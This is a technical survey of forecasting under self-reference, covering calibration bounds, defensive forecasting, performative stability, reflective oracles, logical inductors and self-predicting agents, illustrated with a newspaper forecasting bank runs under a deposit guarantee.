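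A deterministic forecasting rule can fail even if the weather doesn't react to the forecasts. An opponent who knows the rule can work out in advance what it will announce and write down a whole sequence of weather that defeats it.

The result depends on treating 49.9% and 50% as separate forecasts. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) considers a forecaster who announces 1/2 on odd days and 1/2 − 1/n on each even day n. Dawid's rule makes the odd days dry and the even days wet. Nearly all the forecasts are close to 1/2 and it rains on half of the days, so the forecasts look nearly calibrated when nearby ones are grouped together. The paper concludes that calibration is unstable under small changes in its definition.

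### Drawing the forecast at random

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated whatever happens. In each round, she sets the probability of announcing each possible forecast, an adversary chooses the outcome, and then she draws her forecast at random. The adversary may know these probabilities and everything that happened in earlier rounds, but not the result of the draw (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022, *Faster online calibration without randomization*).

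Sergiu Hart later gave a proof that shows why this helps. If the forecaster knew the probability of rain that nature had chosen for the next day, she could announce it rounded to the nearest of N evenly spaced values. Over T forecasts, rounding would add at most about T/N to her calibration error. Chance variation would add about √(T/N) at each of the N values, or √(NT) in total. With N = T^(1/3), both amounts are about T^(2/3). The minimax theorem then implies that some randomised strategy does as well without knowing nature's choice. For a million forecasts, N is 100 and the calibration error is about 10,000, or one percentage point per forecast, ignoring constant factors.

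The grid has to become finer as T grows. V'yugin (2008) proves in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* that if neighbouring values stay at least Δ apart, an adversary who chooses the outcomes can cause a lasting error of at least Δ/4 per forecast, either among the forecasts above 1/2 or among the rest. For a forecaster who uses whole percentages, that error is at least a quarter of a percentage point.

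The main limitation for self-referential prediction is the order of moves. Foster and Vohra's result would apply if the government had to decide about the deposit guarantee knowing only the newspaper's odds of printing each number. But governments and depositors read the printed number before they act. Whichever number the newspaper draws, the government responds to it when deciding about the guarantee, so each forecast still misses by at least 1/2 and the calibration error is at least T/2.

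### How small can calibration error be?

Even when nature can't see the draw, nobody knows exactly how fast calibration error has to grow. The T^(2/3) bound was the best known for more than two decades. *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) lowered the exponent by an unspecified amount and proved that nature can force an error of order T^0.54389. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) gave a fast algorithm that beats the old bound. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) proved the best explicit exponent, 0.662942288. For a million forecasts, this reduces the bound by only about 5%, ignoring constant factors.

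If the forecaster must also be calibrated within groups, such as small and large banks, the old exponent of 2/3 can't be improved. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that three groups are enough to force an error of order T^(2/3) if group membership may depend on the forecast as well as the case.

A less strict measure, *smooth calibration error*, treats nearby forecasts as nearly the same. It is the largest total of f(p_t)(y_t − p_t) over T rounds for any weighting f that stays between −1 and 1 and has a slope of at most 1. Here p_t is the forecast in round t, and y_t is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) proves that no forecaster can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than √T, which is the rate the best known forecaster achieves. The AI model GPT-6 Astra helped develop the ideas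 for the proof.

If nature tosses a fair coin T times, the number of heads typically differs from T/2 by about √T. This doesn't force an error of √T, because a forecaster can cancel most of the error by shifting her forecasts slightly up or down. Ji and Gu's opponent penalizes such corrections. When events have so far been more common than forecast, it raises the probability of the next event above 1/2. To make up for her past underestimates, the forecaster must then overestimate this higher probability, so her overestimates all occur at forecasts above 1/2, where they can be detected with a smooth weighting.

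| Kind of calibration error | Nature can force about | A forecaster can guarantee about | For a million forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact forecasts | T^0.544 | T^0.663 | 1,800 to 9,500 |
| Exact forecasts within groups | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Smooth | √T | √T | 1,000 |

The table ignores constant and logarithmic factors, and its first two upper bounds require that nature not see the number drawn.

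Ji and Gu also describe a deterministic forecaster, published in 2025, that comes close to calibration on every sequence of outcomes. After T rounds, changing its forecasts by at most 2√T + 1 in total would make its record perfectly calibrated. For a million forecasts, that is an average change of at most about 0.2 percentage points. This bound holds for every sequence, so it holds even when outcomes react to the announced number, including under the deposit guarantee. This is possible because the forecasts are changed afterwards, with the outcomes held fixed. A record of forecasts just above and just below 1/2 becomes calibrated if they are all changed to 1/2 afterwards, but if the newspaper had published 1/2 every time, every bank would have had a run.

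### A forecast that no bet can beat

Vovk and colleagues show how a deterministic forecaster can obtain this kind of guarantee with a method called *defensive forecasting*. They imagine a sceptic who bets against the forecasts. In each round, the sceptic announces a stake S(p) for every possible forecast p, the forecaster announces p, and the sceptic wins S(p)(y − p). A positive stake pays off if the event happens and a negative one if it doesn't.

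If S is continuous, the forecaster can always prevent the sceptic from winning. If S(p) = 0 for some p, she announces that p and no money changes hands. Otherwise, by the intermediate value theorem, S is positive everywhere or negative everywhere. If it is positive, she announces 1, and the sceptic can't gain because y − 1 can't be positive. If it is negative, she announces 0, and the sceptic can't gain because y can't be negative. Simon used the same theorem in his argument about elections, but he applied it to the voters' response, which the forecaster may not know and which may jump. Here it applies to the sceptic's rule, which the forecaster can design herself.

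To turn this into a forecasting method, let the sceptic bet on faults in the past forecasts. Let A be the sum of all past errors y − p, and let B be the same sum with each error multiplied by its forecast. If the sceptic's stake is A + Bp, and the next forecast p has an error e, then A² + B² changes by

2e(A + Bp) + e²(1 + p²).

The first term is twice the sceptic's winnings, so it is never positive, and the second is at most 2. After T forecasts, A² + B² is therefore at most 2T, so neither sum can exceed √(2T). For 20,000 forecasts this limit is 200, or an average of one percentage point per forecast. The calculation makes no assumption about where the outcomes come from, so each one may depend on the forecast just announced.

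The full method, called K29, uses many overlapping tests, each concentrated around one value of p. For each candidate forecast, it adds up the past errors, giving more weight to errors made at similar forecasts. It then searches for a candidate where this sum is zero by repeatedly halving the interval.

The tests determine how useful the forecasts are. If the sceptic checks only the sum of all errors, the forecaster can announce 1 whenever past events have outnumbered the total she forecast and 0 whenever they have fallen short. The sum then stays between -1 and 1, although she has said nothing useful about any particular day. Tests around each value of p rule this out. Against Dawid's rule, K29's forecasts move towards 1/2. Continuous tests can't sharply separate forecasts just below 1/2 from those just above, so they don't detect that rain follows only the lower forecasts. Vovk and colleagues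 note that nobody who reads the forecasts with limited precision could detect it either.

*Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) identifies the same division throughout the subject. Minimax arguments establish calibration for exact forecasts, which requires randomness, while fixed-point arguments establish a continuous version that doesn't require it.

### From a sequence of forecasts to a predictor

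Perdomo uses methods like K29 to build a predictor that works for any response of the outcomes. The description x of a case comes from a fixed distribution. The predictor draws a forecast p, and the outcome y may depend in any way on x and on the number drawn. The predictor is *performatively multicalibrated* for a collection C of tests if

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every test c in C.

If c is always 1, the condition requires the average forecast to match the overall frequency of the event. If c is 1 for small banks and 0 for others, the average forecast for small banks must match their frequency of runs, though the tolerance is looser if small banks are rare. A test can also depend on p, for example to check only forecasts near 30% among small banks. Calibration within many groups at once is called *multicalibration*.

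To find such a predictor, the learner runs an online algorithm on n cases, announcing each forecast and observing the outcome before moving to the next case. This produces n versions of the forecasting rule, one from each round. For a new case, the final predictor picks one of the n versions at random and announces its forecast. The online guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, so it holds even when the outcomes react to the forecasts. The only other error comes from the difference between the outcomes observed in training and the average outcomes under the same forecasts.

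With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on every test is at most

R(n)/n + 4√((ln|C| + ln(1/δ))/n),

where R(n) is the online algorithm's bound on the total error for any test, and |C| is the number of tests. For K29 and any finite list of continuous tests with values between −1 and 1, R(n) is at most √(n|C|). With 100 tests and a 1% risk of failure, about 196,000 cases are enough for an error of 0.05. Halving the error takes four times as many cases. No method can improve on this rate in general, since it already applies to estimating a frequency that forecasts don't affect.

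Perdomo also proves that a predictor that passes suitable tests is performatively stable under squared error. Let h(x) be the forecast of a rival model. On any case,

(y − h)² − (y − p)² = (p − h)² + 2(p − h)(y − p).

If the predictor passes the tests c = p and c = h, the last term averages to nearly zero. The first term on the right can't be negative, so the rival can't do noticeably better on the data that the predictor produces.

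### Calibrated but uninformative

Passing such tests doesn't make a predictor useful. In Perdomo's example, a forecast p of 1/2 or less makes the true probability p + 0.01, and a higher forecast makes it p − 0.01. Since every forecast misses by one percentage point, none is a fixed point. The predictor announces 1/2 half the time and 1/2 + α the other half, where α is a tiny number. The two errors have opposite signs, and the average for a test c is

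0.005 × (c(1/2) − c(1/2 + α)),

which approaches zero for any continuous c as α shrinks.

The event then happens about half the time, and the forecasts hardly vary. Their mean squared error is about 0.25, the same as the variance of the outcomes, so the forecasts explain none of that variance. No fixed forecast has a higher error. A forecaster who always announced 0 would also miss the event's frequency by one percentage point, but the event would happen only 1% of the time and her mean squared error would be 0.01. The predictor's error is 25 times as large only because its forecasts make the event so hard to predict.

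The theorem covers only tests that are continuous in p, and in the proof, α is chosen after the test. Perdomo's claim in the introduction that this predictor passes all bounded tests is therefore too strong. For example, a test that equals 1 at exactly 1/2 and −1 everywhere else gives an average of 0.01, however small α is.

### Any no-regret algorithm produces a stable mixture

Perdomo's result requires that people's descriptions stay the same. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, remove this restriction by using mixtures of models. An institution that uses a mixture draws a model from it at random for each case, and people respond to the model drawn. The mixture is ε-stable if no single model would have an average loss more than ε lower than the mixture's on the data the mixture produces. A stable model in the earlier sense is a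 stable mixture with only one model.

By the main theorem, if any deterministic no-regret algorithm runs for T rounds, the mixture that gives equal weight to the T models it deployed is stable to within the algorithm's regret divided by T, on average over the data. This holds for any distribution map. This generality is useful because sharp cut-offs are common. Farina and Perdomo cite a study of public schools in Wisconsin, where the chance of graduating jumps at the predicted risk that triggers extra help.

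The proof compares the deployed models with an arbitrary alternative model θ′. In round t, the observed advantage of θ′ is ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − ℓ(z_t; θ′). Its expected advantage is the average of this difference over D(θ_t), the distribution of data that results from deploying θ_t. Because the algorithm chooses θ_t before z_t is drawn from D(θ_t), the observed advantage equals the expected advantage on average, given everything that happened in earlier rounds.

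The differences between the two form a *martingale difference sequence*, like the winnings from a series of fair bets whose stakes may depend on earlier results. Their sum therefore has mean zero whatever D is. By definition, the observed advantages add up to at most the regret, so the rival's expected advantage over the mixture is at most the regret divided by T.

Farina and Perdomo compare this with known results for single models. The table shows how the error shrinks with the number of rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the table, ρ is the stretching factor from the theory of retraining.

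| Setting | One stable model | Stable mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly curved loss, ρ below 1 | 1/T | 1/T |
| Strongly curved loss, ρ above 1 by a fixed amount | PPAD-complete to find | 1/T |
| Squared or logarithmic loss, any response | May not exist | 1/T |
| Any convex loss, any response | May not exist | 1/√T |

A stable mixture is easier to find than a stable model, so the theorem doesn't contradict the hardness results. It also extends to any number of institutions whose models affect one another's data, such as competing navigation services. If each uses a no-regret algorithm, the mixture over their joint history is stable for all of them.

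A mixture of T models requires T deployments, which can be impractical. In a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduce the number to about d·log(1/ε) for a model with d parameters, a convex loss and a target error of ε. For ten parameters and ε = 0.001, that is about 70 deployments, compared with about a million for gradient descent, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. They also prove that, for errors this small, no method can use far fewer deployments in the worst case.

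The second paper points out that the existence of stable mixtures also follows from the minimax theorem. Suppose the institution knew the odds with which an opponent would pick a rival model. It could deploy the average of the possible rivals, which, for a convex loss, does at least as well on any data as the rivals do on average. The minimax theorem then gives a mixture that does as well without knowing those odds, as in the proof for calibration. If ρ is at most 1, the institution doesn't need to randomise in the end, because the average of the models in the mixture is itself a stable model. (This requires a slightly stronger form of stability, which the new algorithm provides.)

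### What the guarantees mean for the deposit guarantee

Suppose the newspaper prints 49.9% for half of the banks and 50.1% for the rest, choosing at random. A run follows every 49.9% and never follows a 50.1%, so each forecast misses by 0.501 and the mean squared error is 0.251. On the same outcomes, the best constant forecast is 50%, which would have an error of 0.25, so the mixture is stable to within about 0.001. The newspaper can't replace the mixture with its average, because if it printed 50% every time, every bank would have a run.

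The averaging newspaper described earlier arrives at a similar mixture by itself. Suppose it starts at 0, as before, but doesn't count that forecast as data. For squared error, the theorem guarantees that the resulting mixture is within (ln T + 1)/T of stable after T rounds, which is 0.008 after 1,000 rounds. The actual distance is about 0.003.

Here stability doesn't increase the newspaper's performative risk. Every forecast misses by at least 1/2, so 0.25 is the lowest mean squared error that any newspaper could achieve. In Perdomo's example, the same error of 0.25 was the highest possible. The guarantees are the same in both cases.

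Whether the newspaper counts as calibrated depends on the test. If its two numbers are 1/2 − a and 1/2 + a, the average of c(p)(y − p) is

½(½ + a) × (c(½ − a) − c(½ + a)).

With a = 0.001, this gives:

| Test c(p) | Average of c(p)(y − p) |
|---|---|
| 1 for every forecast | 0 |
| 1 for forecasts that round to 50%, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| p itself | −0.0005 |
| Rises steadily from 0 at 49.9% to 1 at 50.1% | −0.25 |
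| 1 for forecasts below 50%, otherwise 0 | 0.25 |

The newspaper fails the fourth test even though that test is continuous. The result depends on how much the test changes between the newspaper's two numbers. If the test's slope is never more than L, the average is at most about aL/2 in size. If a finite list of continuous tests is fixed in advance, the newspaper can pass them all by bringing its two numbers close enough together. It also passes any test that depends only on the bank, as long as it uses the same odds for every bank. But it fails every test that clearly separates the lower number from the higher one, and its calibration error for exact forecasts is 0.501 per forecast.

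In both Perdomo's theorem and Farina and Perdomo's, the outcome may depend on the number or model that the institution draws. This is possible because both theorems guarantee less than Foster and Vohra's, whose forecaster must be calibrated at each exact value. External regret is similarly limited because the rival must be a single fixed model, which can't adjust to the draw. On the newspaper's record, a rule that replaced every 49.9% with 100% and every 50.1% with 0% would have made no errors. A depositor who knows how the guarantee works can apply this rule while reading the newspaper, because 49.9% means there will be a run and 50.1% means there won't.

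## How can a predictor model a world that contains itself?

The guarantees for calibration and regret hold however outcomes react to forecasts, so the forecaster doesn't need to understand the reaction. A forecaster who wants to understand it needs a model of the depositors, the government and everyone else who responds to her. That model has to include her own forecasting method, because other people's behaviour depends on it. She can't simply simulate such a world, because if the newspaper's system predicts the government's system by running it, and the government's system predicts the newspaper's in the same way, neither simulation finishes.

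### The diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a *diagonal argument* to show that no machine can learn every pattern that a machine can produce. For any predictor program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and computes the probability that the next digit is 1, one can build an environment that contains a copy of the predictor. In each round, the environment runs the copy on the sequence so far. It then produces a 1 if the computed probability is below 1/2 and a 0 otherwise, so the prediction is off by at least 1/2 every time. Because the environment is also a program, only slightly longer than the predictor, no computable predictor succeeds in every computable environment.

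This response has the same form as the one in the all-or-nothing deposit guarantee, except that it doesn't depend on an announcement. A newspaper can keep its forecasts private so that readers can't react to them, but privacy doesn't help when the environment can compute the forecasts itself.

A second program that contains the environment's code would predict every digit of the sequence correctly, but there is another environment in which that program fails.

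Solomonoff induction, a theory from the 1960s, avoids Putnam's result by giving up computability. It averages the predictions of all programs, with more weight on shorter ones, and its predictions converge to the truth in every computable environment. A computer can approximate this average from below but cannot determine how close the approximation is. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, argues that diagonalisation defeats this strategy too. One difficulty is that an environment powerful enough to compute Solomonoff's predictions could do the opposite of each one. A predictor whose world contains systems like itself has to predict environments as powerful as it is.

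### An oracle for programs that use the oracle

In computer science, an *oracle* is a hypothetical device that answers questions a program couldn't answer by itself. A halting oracle, for example, determines whether any ordinary program will eventually stop. It doesn't help two players predict each other, because players that use the oracle are no longer ordinary programs.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define an oracle that answers questions about programs with access to the same oracle. A query consists of a program M and a number p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. If M always finishes with a 0 or a 1, the rules are:

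- If the probability is above p, the oracle answers "yes".
- If the probability is below p, the oracle answers "no".
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any fixed chance of "yes".

A program can use such an oracle to predict another program's output without running that program, because each query can halve the range of possible output probabilities.

Suppose a program queries the oracle about itself with p = 1/2 and reverses the answer, outputting 1 for "no" and 0 for "yes". Let q be the oracle's chance of answering "yes". The program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. A second program asks the same question about itself and copies the answer, so it outputs 1 with probability q. The table shows which values of q obey the rules.

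| Chance of "yes", q | Program that does the opposite | Program that copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Outputs 1 for certain, so the answer should be "yes" | Never outputs 1: consistent |
| Between 0 and 1/2 | Probability above 1/2, so q should be 1 | Probability below 1/2, so q should be 0 |
| 1/2 | Probability 1/2: consistent | Probability 1/2: consistent |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Probability below 1/2, so q should be 0 | Probability above 1/2, so q should be 1 |
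| 1 | Never outputs 1, so the answer should be "no" | Outputs 1 for certain: consistent |

The oracle has one consistent behaviour for the program that does the opposite and three for the program that copies. It also has to answer every other query, but this doesn't rule out any of the three, because Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one can fix an oracle's answer to any query in advance and still find consistent answers to all the rest.

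If the first program uses a threshold of 0.7 instead of 1/2, the oracle must answer "yes" 30% of the time, and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.7.

### Why a consistent oracle exists

The existence proof treats the oracle as a fixed point. A candidate consists of two infinite lists, one giving the oracle's probability of answering "yes" to each query and the other giving each program's probability of outputting 1. The proof revises a candidate in two steps.

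1. For each query (M, p), compare p with M's entry in the second list. If the entry is higher, the new chance of "yes" is 1. If it is lower, the new chance is 0. If they are equal, any chance is allowed.
2. For each program M, look at the first thing it does. If it stops, its new entry is 1 or 0, depending on its output. If it takes an ordinary step, treat what remains as a program in its own right and copy that program's old entry. If it tosses a coin or calls the oracle, average the old entries of the possible continuations, weighted by their probabilities.

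If a candidate is one of its own revisions, its first list describes a reflective oracle. Step 1 sometimes allows a range of values, so the proof needs Kakutani's theorem rather than Brouwer's. It uses a version for infinite lists that Ky Fan published in 1952. The theorem applies only because the oracle can randomise at the threshold.

The proof also covers programs that may run forever, but it constrains their entries less. A program that never produces any output can have any entry between 0 and 1.

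### The oracle chooses the equilibrium

Fallenstein and colleagues use reflective oracles to build players that treat their opponents as an ordinary part of the world. To choose between two actions, a player asks the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ + ½(u₁ − u₀),

where u₁ and u₀ are the expected utilities of the actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. This exceeds 1/2 exactly when the first action is better. The player takes the first action if the oracle answers "yes" and the second if it answers "no". The utilities depend on what the other players do, which depends on the oracle's answers to their queries.

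Players of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and for each equilibrium of the game there is a reflective oracle that produces it. Suppose two depositors must each decide whether to withdraw their savings. Withdrawing is worth 0.6 whatever the other does. Staying is worth 1 if the other stays and nothing if the other withdraws. This game has three equilibria: both stay, both withdraw, or each withdraws with probability 0.4. All three are consistent with perfect mutual prediction, so whether the bank survives depends on which oracle the depositors use.

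### Prices for sentences about prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) introduced the *logical inductor*, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and updates them every day. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. A program qualifies as a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

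A standard device from logic lets us write, for each day n, a sentence that means "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". If the price is 40 cents, the sentence is true, and a buyer gains 60 cents per share. If the price is 60 cents, the sentence is false, and a seller gains 60 cents per share. If the prices kept missing 50 cents by a wide margin, a trader could profit without limit, so they must converge to 50 cents. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, states the theorem that for any threshold p, the prices converge to p.

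A price of 49.9 cents makes the sentence certainly true, but traders can't exploit this because the definition admits only those whose orders change continuously with the price. Buying at any price below 50 cents and selling at any other would profit every day, but this strategy is excluded because it jumps at 50 cents. Defensive forecasting restricts the sceptic's bets in the same way, and the result has the same weakness. Each day's price still misses the truth by about 50 cents, so the limit is not a fixed point.

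A logical inductor can be computable despite the diagonal argument because it is still wrong about each self-referential sentence. These sentences act as Putnam's environment, which does the opposite of what the predictor expects, and the inductor's error on each one is as large as that environment requires. A reflective oracle gives the exact probability of the program's output, but only because the oracle's random answers make that output random too.

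Logical inductors also learn to distinguish a price from its approximate value. Suppose a sentence says that its own price on some future day will be below 0.5. Given that the future price will be exactly 0.5, a logical inductor assigns the sentence a very low probability, because 0.5 is not below 0.5. Given only that the price will be extremely close to 0.5, it assigns a probability of about 0.5. For sentences in general, the probability it assigns given that the future price will exceed 0.95 is at least about 0.95, so it in effect treats its later prices as better informed.

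A second sentence might mean "today's price of this sentence is at least 50 cents". A price near $1 makes it true and a price near zero makes it false, so traders have little to gain at either price. The argument that fixed the first sentence's price at 50 cents doesn't determine which of these two prices the market reaches. The theorem also doesn't specify how many days convergence takes, and the known algorithm is far too slow to run in practice.

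### A grain of truth

A reflective oracle makes accurate mutual prediction possible, but players who don't initially know each other's strategies also have to learn them. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who play the same game repeatedly and update their beliefs about each other by Bayes' rule. If each player's beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, the players learn to predict each other and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

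A small grain of truth is enough because Bayesian averaging limits the player's extra loss. Let w be the probability the player initially gives the true strategy. Since that strategy is part of the average, the player's probability for any sequence of events is at least w times its true probability. The player's total logarithmic loss is therefore at most ln(1/w) more than that of someone who knew the strategy. If w is one in a thousand, the limit is about 6.9 over the whole future, or an average of less than 0.00001 per round over a million rounds. This holds even if the strategy involves learning and keeps changing its behaviour.

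It is difficult to find beliefs that contain a grain of truth when the other players are also Bayesian. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a small example. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If each player considers only strategies of the form "cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, then defect forever", the best response to any beliefs about these strategies has the same form. But if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, their best responses are no longer in the set of strategies they consider. Adding those responses to the set changes the players' beliefs, which changes their best responses again.

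If a player considers every computable strategy, its best response is not computable, so the player falls outside the class it considers. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, instead use the class of programs that have access to one shared reflective oracle. The Bayesian average over these programs is also the output of such a program, because the oracle can answer questions about the program that computes the average. A program in the class can also compute the best response by using the oracle to compare actions and break ties, so the players belong to the class they are trying to predict.

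In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues point out that the 2016 paper concentrated on players who don't know which game they are in, and didn't correctly state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They solve that problem by proving that in any computable repeated game whose payoffs the players know, Bayesian players who use the shared oracle eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium.

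If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues give an example based on matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. Either could win every round by changing strategy. But each starts out strongly believing that any deviation will lead to zero reward forever, so neither deviates, and neither sees evidence against the belief.

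*Thompson sampling* solves this problem by adding exploration. From time to time, the player draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Leike and colleagues show that if all players do this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches 1, even in an unknown game. The players must accept some losses while they explore, as a newspaper would if it published trial forecasts to learn about bank runs.

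### What the oracle costs

No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is *limit-computable*, meaning a program can produce guesses for each answer that converge to the right value. At stage k, the program looks for a table of answers to the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It tests each table by running the programs in those queries for k steps, and it backtracks if it can't extend a table consistently. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so every part of the search eventually settles. But the program can't detect when that has happened, so nobody could know how far to trust its current guess. Wyeth and colleagues extend the result from programs with two possible outputs to programs with any finite number.

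The search also has to choose among fixed points. For the program that copies the oracle's answer, three behaviours are consistent, and the result may depend on the order in which the search tries its tables. Alphabetical order had the same role in Michael's algorithm. If the oracle doesn't have to be limit-computable, the choice is even wider, because the oracle can assign any output probabilities to programs that never finish. Wyeth and colleagues note that any probability distribution over sequences, even an uncomputable one, is therefore computable with some reflective oracle.

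The convergence results partly depend on this freedom. In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved that if random amounts are added to the payoffs in a game like matching pennies, Bayesian players almost never learn to predict each other. A player randomises only if two actions have exactly equal value, and random payoffs almost never produce an exact tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their setting doesn't allow payoffs to vary by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make two values exactly equal. This answers the objection formally, but it means the players can randomise only because the oracle creates the ties.

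The assumption that everyone uses the same oracle is harder to defend. In the game with two depositors, one depositor's oracle might lead to staying and the other's to withdrawing, and each would predict the other wrongly. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify for people in general, though they suggest it might suit people who share a culture. They consider it more reasonable when a single agent predicts itself.

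### Predicting one's own actions

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a *universe*, a program that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent averages over these hypotheses and uses each action it takes as evidence about which universe it is in.

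Such an agent can therefore treat its own actions as evidence about other agents. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma once. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. The agent gives probability c to its opponent being an exact copy that will do the same as it does. Otherwise, the opponent cooperates with probability 1/2. If the agent's own action doesn't change c, its expected payoff is 2c + (1 − c) = 1 + c from cooperating and c + 2(1 − c) = 2 − c from defecting, so it cooperates if c is above 1/2. Orthodox game theory recommends defection even against a copy, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

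The calculation requires the agent to be uncertain about what it will do. If it gave cooperation a probability of zero, the expected payoff given that it cooperates would be undefined. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require the agent to give every possible history a positive probability, a condition they call a *grain of uncertainty*.

They also need a grain of truth, and they show that a reflective oracle can provide it. They construct an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, which is a Solomonoff-style average over programs that can query an oracle about the average itself. They prove that it exists and that its predictions converge to the true probabilities in every universe that one of these programs generates.

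The theorem applies to the deposit guarantee. Suppose the government asks the oracle each month whether the predicted probability of a bank run exceeds 1/2, and guarantees deposits if the answer is "yes". A run then happens exactly when the answer is "no". Any prediction other than 1/2 produces a definite answer and is wrong by more than 1/2. Since the predictions must converge to the truth, they must be exactly 1/2 from some month on, and the probability that the oracle answers "yes" must approach 1/2.

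No forecast was accurate under the original guarantee, but the prediction now becomes accurate because the government no longer reads the number itself. It learns about the number only by asking the oracle, whose answer at exactly 1/2 can be random. The theorem doesn't cover a government that reads the number and always withholds the guarantee at 1/2.

If depositors run whenever the oracle answers "yes", the theorem allows the predictions to converge to 0, 1/2 or 1. Meulemans and colleagues leave open whether a given prior allows more than one reflective universal inductor. The new construction has different drawbacks from a reflective oracle.

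| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a query asks about | The output of any program with access to the oracle | The predictor's own probability for the next digit |
| Programs that never finish | The oracle assigns their missing probability arbitrarily | Their missing probability is left out of the average |
| Initial beliefs | Agents can have different ones | All agents must share the same ones |
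| Planning | Can cover an unlimited future | Approximate, and covers a limited number of steps at a time |

Planning is limited because each program must set a cap on its queries before it outputs each digit. Neither construction is computable, because both predict successfully in every computable environment, and the diagonal argument shows that no computable predictor can do this.

### Accurate self-prediction and poor decisions

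An agent can predict its own behaviour correctly and still behave badly. *AIXI*, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, considers all computable environments and plans over an unlimited future. In 2023 Elliot Catt and co-authors proposed *Self-AIXI*, which replaces most of this planning with self-prediction. Self-AIXI compares the actions available now, assuming that it will afterwards act as its model of itself predicts. They showed that it comes to act like AIXI under certain conditions, including that its own strategy is among those it considers. Wyeth and colleagues showed that a reflective oracle can satisfy this condition.

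Another condition concerns how the agent values actions it wouldn't normally take. Suppose that doing nothing earns 1 point per round. Pressing a first button earns nothing, but pressing a second button immediately afterwards earns 10. If Self-AIXI's self-model wrongly predicts that it wouldn't press the second button, pressing the first seems worse than doing nothing, so the agent never presses it. The self-model then correctly predicts everything the agent does, and the agent never tests its one false prediction, which is about what it would do after pressing the first button.

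An agent that planned two steps ahead would find the 10 points, but would miss a reward that required three buttons. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of planning steps, there are a computable environment and a Solomonoff prior with which the agent never settles on the best response to its own beliefs, even though those beliefs contain a grain of truth. This disproves a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that their condition holds for all reasonable classes of hypotheses.

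The problem disappears if the agent plans further and further ahead and its approximation errors shrink to zero. Its behaviour then approaches the best response to its beliefs, but those beliefs may still be wrong about actions it never takes.

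## What does learnability mean when the world remembers or anticipates the predictor?

Readers react differently to a 60% forecast from a newspaper with a record of false alarms than to the same forecast from one that has always been right. The distribution map can't represent this, because it requires that deploying the same model twice produce the same data. It also can't represent people who know a predictor's habits and act on them before it announces anything. In either case, a learner that judges each choice only by what followed it can settle on a bad policy without detecting the problem.

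### Populations with a memory

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a *transition map*, Tr. If the data currently follow the distribution d and the institution deploys the model θ, the next distribution is

d′ = Tr(d; θ).

Loan applicants adapt to a new scoring rule starting from whatever they did to satisfy the old one. A distribution and a model form a *stable pair* if deploying the model leaves the distribution unchanged and no other model has a lower loss on that distribution.

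We can put their main example in terms of share prices. Suppose that the last price was d dollars, an analyst publishes a forecast of p dollars, and the next price is

1 + εd + εp

dollars. If the market had no memory, the price would be 1 + εp, and an analyst who kept publishing the latest price as her next forecast would converge for any positive ε below 1. With memory, publishing the latest price makes the next one 1 + 2εd, which converges only if ε is below 1/2. At ε = 0.4, the price approaches 5 dollars. At ε = 0.6, it grows without limit.

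A better forecaster wouldn't solve this. At ε = 0.6 there is no stable pair, because no positive price satisfies d = 1 + 1.2d. Yet every round has an accurate forecast. If the last price was 1 dollar, a forecast of 4 dollars produces a price of 4 dollars. The accurate forecasts for the next two rounds are 8.50 and 15.25 dollars. An analyst who published this fixed point every round would inflate the price faster than one who always published the previous price.

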